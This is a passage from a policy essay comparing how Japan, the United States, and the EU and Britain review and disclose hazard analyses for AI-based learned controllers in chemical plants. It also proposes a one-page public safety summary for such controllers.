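Certified operators have fewer of these duties. ENEOS, then called JXTG, described an earlier version of the scheme in 2019. From 2017, companies with a "super certification" could run equipment for up to eight years instead of four without a shutdown, and could make a wider range of changes without permission. One of the first two sites to qualify was ENEOS's Kawasaki refinery, where the company later introduced its learned controllers.

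METI held 37 meetings with trade groups and companies between June and September 2021, and some participants asked to skip the permission step because it took time. METI's replacement scheme largely allows this. A certified operator can make all but the most important changes without permission and tell the governor afterwards. The operator keeps its hazard prevention rule on site, hands it over only if the governor asks, and inspects its own equipment.

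To qualify, a company must meet four requirements, which METI listed in 2023: commitment from top management, advanced risk management, use of technology, and cybersecurity. METI had argued in 2021 that capable companies should manage their own safety, subject to spot inspections and the threat of losing certification. This is reasonable for familiar equipment, which a good operator knows better than a prefectural official does. It is riskier for learned controllers, because using advanced technology helps a company qualify, and fewer outsiders then look at its changes in advance.

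The scheme can also limit public access, because a prefecture can release only the documents it holds and may never receive a certified operator's hazard prevention rule. Anyone can request documents under a prefecture's information disclosure rules, although these usually protect a company's legitimate business interests.

Companies are free to publish more. The Kanagawa Institute of Industrial Science and Technology, a public research body, has put its hazard prevention rule online. Its equipment uses gases such as argon, nitrogen and carbon dioxide, which don't burn, so it had less reason for secrecy than a butadiene plant would.

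### The United States: employees can read the analysis

The American workplace rule dates from OSHA's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992) and doesn't mention AI. It would generally cover a butadiene column if the process held at least 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) of flammable gas in one place.

A plant covered by the rule must put a new controller through management of change, which includes considering its effect on safety and health. But the eCFR text, current to August 2026, requires a full hazard analysis only at the start and then at least every five years. A plant that updated its HAZOP in January 2021 and switched on a learned controller in January 2022 could approve the controller with a short change form, and the HAZOP team might not review it until January 2026.

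A modified plant needs a pre-startup safety review only if the change is big enough to alter its "process safety information", which includes instrument diagrams, safe operating limits and interlocks. Installing a plant's first learned controller probably meets that test, because engineers would have to draw its connection to the valves on the instrument diagram, but retraining the model probably doesn't.

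The rule gives workers much stronger access rights. Employers must consult employees on the hazard analysis and let them and their representatives see it. For example, an operator who wanted to know whether the high-level alarm shares a transmitter with the AI could ask for the worksheet. An employer can require a confidentiality agreement, but it can't withhold necessary information from the people who carry out the analysis on trade-secret grounds.

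This may not be enough if the vendor holds the secret. The duty falls on the employer, and an employer that never received the reward formula cannot hand it over. A plant could deal with this in its contract with the vendor.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs a second scheme, the Risk Management Program, to protect people living nearby. EPA based the program's strictest tier on OSHA's rule in 1996, according to *RMP Rulemaking Redux* by the American law firm Beveridge & Diamond. J. J. Keller's *Management of change* (2024) shows that the two agencies' requirements for reviewing changes are almost identical.

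EPA has changed its rules on public disclosure several times. According to EPA's *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026), the agency introduced disclosure duties in 2017, cut them back in 2019, restored many in 2024, and began reconsidering them in March 2025. The 2024 rule lets people who live or work within six miles of a site request its chemical names, accident history and emergency information, but not its hazard analysis.

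EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), published on 24 February, proposes changes to the rules on public information, outside audits and employee participation. The changes would save companies an estimated $235–240 million a year. Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), a law firm's summary, reported in August that the comment period had closed and that a final rule was likely later in the year. EPA appears not to have issued one by early December. Neither the current rules nor the proposed ones would let neighbours read a HAZOP, so for learned controllers the decision matters mainly for outside audits and the role of employees.

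### The EU and Britain: a report that the public can request

The EU's Seveso III Directive (2012) applies to sites that hold dangerous substances at or above set quantities. For liquefied flammable gas, the basic duties begin at 50 tonnes and the full duties at 200. The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH) put the directive into British law and stayed in force after Britain left the EU. Both texts may have been amended since.

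All Seveso sites need a policy for preventing major accidents and a way of putting it into practice. Under the directive, a safety management system should include procedures for identifying hazards in normal and abnormal operation, and for planning modifications. Those procedures would apply to a learned controller. If the modification could have "significant consequences for major-accident hazards", the operator must also review its safety documents and tell the regulator about any updates before going ahead.

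A company could argue that two valves behind a reliable interlock don't reach that threshold. That is fair if the interlock is independent and would protect the plant at the worst pair of valve settings, but the company can only know this by doing the analysis. The operator is the first to judge whether a controller is significant, so a regulator may not hear about one that the operator wrongly considers insignificant.

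The operator of a site with the full duties must also write a safety report, which describes possible major accidents, what could trigger them, and the measures that prevent them, and must review it at least every five years. In Britain, HSE and an environmental regulator examine the report together and can stop a site from operating if its precautions are seriously deficient.

The public can ask for the site's safety report, but the operator may ask the regulator to withhold parts of it for reasons such as public security or commercial confidentiality. If the regulator agrees, it releases an amended version, which might be only a non-technical summary. Someone who asks about a learned controller could therefore receive either a useful account of how a column might flood or just a paragraph stating that the site handles flammable gas. Even the full report may not discuss a particular controller,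 because it covers the whole site.

### Is a retrained model a change?

Suppose an American plant retrains its controller, and its managers want to know whether they can install the new model without a review. The new model has the same inputs, outputs and output limits as the old one and runs on the same computer. Management of change doesn't apply to a "replacement in kind", which the rule defines as "a replacement which satisfies the design specification".

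There is a reasonable case that a plant can install a retrained model without a new review. When a pump wears out, the plant can fit another of the same specification without a review, even though no two pumps are exactly alike. The new model likewise fits the old one's specification. If the original HAZOP assumed that the controller might send any command within its limits, the team has already considered the worst that the new model can do. If every version needed a review, a plant that retrained monthly would also fill in 12 forms a year, and people might start signing them without reading them.

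The argument on the other side begins with what the specification leaves out. A pump's specification includes its performance, such as how much liquid it moves at a given pressure. A list of inputs, outputs and limits contains nothing about how the controller behaves. Suppose the controller can recognise 100 different situations and has 121 possible pairs of valve moves in each. The number of different policies that fit the list is:

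121¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10²⁰⁸

Some of them would run the column well and others would flood it. In the hypothetical column from the discussion of output limits, the old model might add steam when waste heat is scarce, while the new one might leave the steam low. Both steam settings are within the limits, but the lower one lets liquid build up.

OSHA's guidance on computer program revisions supports the same conclusion. And retraining is usually meant to change how the controller behaves, as at Yokkaichi and Big West.

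The second argument is stronger. A plant should treat a retrained model as a change unless its design specification covers behaviour as well as connections. The specification could, for example, require the model to keep the level within 5% of its target in 500 simulated disturbances. A new model that passed would be much easier to justify as a replacement in kind. By the rule of three, however, a model that passed all 500 could still fail about 0.6% of similar disturbances. The plant would also have to finalize the tests before training, or engineers could keep retraining until a model passed.

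The HAZOP argument works only if the team assumed the worst possible commands and found that the other safeguards could handle them. If the team assumed that the controller would usually issue sensible commands, the analysis depends on the old model's behaviour, and someone has to check the new model.

The paperwork is a burden, but a plant can reduce it without skipping the review. It could use management of change once to approve a retraining procedure, with set tests, a named person to sign off, and a rule for returning to the old model. Later versions of the model would then need only a short check against the procedure. The US Food and Drug Administration already does something similar for medical devices. A manufacturer can get advance approval for a plan to modify an AI model and test each modification, and doesn't need a new application for changes that follow the plan.

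### Reasons for keeping a hazard review secret

A HAZOP worksheet can reveal how a company makes its product. Hiroshi Sumida, writing in the issue edited by Mitomo and Shibasaki, notes that HAZOP studies rely on confidential plant drawings. Sumida considers this one reason general-purpose AI tools are probably unsuitable for helping with the studies, and suggests that companies use their own closed systems. Trade secrecy is a good reason to withhold flows, compositions and perhaps the reward formula, but not whether an alarm has its own sensor, since a competitor would gain almost nothing from knowing that.

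Security is a better reason to restrict access to these reviews. A complete worksheet shows which failures would cause a fire and which safeguard is meant to prevent it, information that would help anyone planning an attack. The danger is realistic, since attackers planted malware in the safety instrumented system of a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017. A learned controller that sends commands over a network link gives attackers another possible way in.

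Companies also worry about lawsuits. If a company rejects a HAZOP team's recommendation to add another level switch and the column later floods, the worksheet becomes evidence. Publication might encourage companies to fix such problems, but it might also encourage teams to write less down, which would be dangerous because the worksheet is mainly meant to help the people running the plant.

A review is also specific to its site. A level that is safe in one column could flood another, so a plant that copied someone else's limits could become less safe. This is a reason to explain the context of a published analysis. The concern doesn't apply to the causes of failure, because an unfamiliar feed or a shared transmitter could cause trouble on any column.

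### Reasons for publishing it

Each company has only a few years of experience with learned controllers, so plants can learn a lot from each other. Most of the detailed public information about chemical plant failures comes from accidents. For example, we know how the level transmitter at Texas City misled operators because the CSB investigated after 15 people died. Japan's FDMA also publishes accident figures. It counted 427 accidents at plants in petroleum complexes in 2025, including 233 leaks, 170 fires and 11 explosions not caused by earthquakes. But those figures leave out near misses, such as an output limit blocking a command.

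Publication would also let people without a stake in the project check the work. The companies' published assessments leave basic questions open, such as whether the alarm and the controller share a level transmitter. An outside engineer might spot a problem that the project team had become used to. People living near a plant bear some of the risk too, and they have more reason to trust a review that someone independent has read.

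Security and trade secrecy together justify keeping the full worksheet private, but not withholding the date of the review, the method, the kinds of failure the team considered, or how often the safeguards have acted.

### Options between secrecy and publication

Regulators have already tried several ways of releasing part of a hazard review, or of showing it to a limited group.

| Option | Existing example | Main weakness |
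|---|---|---|
| Redacted study | Amended safety reports under Seveso III | The public version may be very vague |
| Standard summary | Risk management plans filed with EPA | Ticking a box for "interlocks" doesn't show that they are independent |
| Supervised reading | US reading rooms for accident scenarios | Readers can take notes but not copies, and have to travel |
| Regulator only | Full COMAH safety reports | The public has to trust the regulator |
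| Independent assessor | Outside audits after accidents, under EPA's 2024 rule | They check compliance, usually after something has gone wrong |
| Publication before construction | Preliminary hazard analyses in New South Wales | Done before the final design, so it misses later changes |

EPA's plans are a useful model because their fixed format makes it easy to compare plants. A company with a process in the strictest tier gives the date and method of its latest hazard analysis, and ticks boxes for hazards such as overfilling and for controls such as relief valves. EPA put a searchable database of the filings online in 2024 but took it down in 2025.

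New South Wales goes further for new plants. A company proposing a potentially hazardous plant normally submits a preliminary hazard analysis with its environmental impact statement, and the state puts both on public display. These analyses often include tables of causes, consequences and safeguards. The industry there has worked this way for decades, so publishing some hazard information is practical.

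A similar summary for a learned controller could fit on one page. This one is for the invented column:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Controller | Sets two heating valves in closed loop; third version of the model |
| Hazard review | HAZOP in March, with a chairperson from outside the company |
| Worst result of a bad command | Column floods and releases flammable gas |
| Safeguards that share no sensor, computer or valve with the AI | High-level trip; relief valve |
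| Who can stop the AI | Any operator on shift, without asking |
| Past year | Operators stopped the AI 9 times; limits blocked 41 commands; no trips |
| Before a new model goes live | Must pass 500 simulated disturbances, then two weeks in advisory mode |

The page contains no flows, compositions or trip points. An attacker would learn that the column has a high-level trip and a relief valve, which most attackers would assume anyway. Publishing the page would be a security risk if the company had no safeguards to list, but a plant without safeguards shouldn't be running.

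The form could be wrong or incomplete, so someone outside the project would need to compare it with the full HAZOP. In Britain, the inspectors who already read a site's safety report could do this. Japan could ask the High Pressure Gas Safety Institute, which the gas law already allows to investigate companies applying for certification. In the United States, OSHA doesn't routinely collect hazard analyses, so a plant would probably have to hire an assessor. The assessor would sign a confidentiality agreement, read the worksheet on site, and publish a short statement confirming the summary or listing what was wrong with it.
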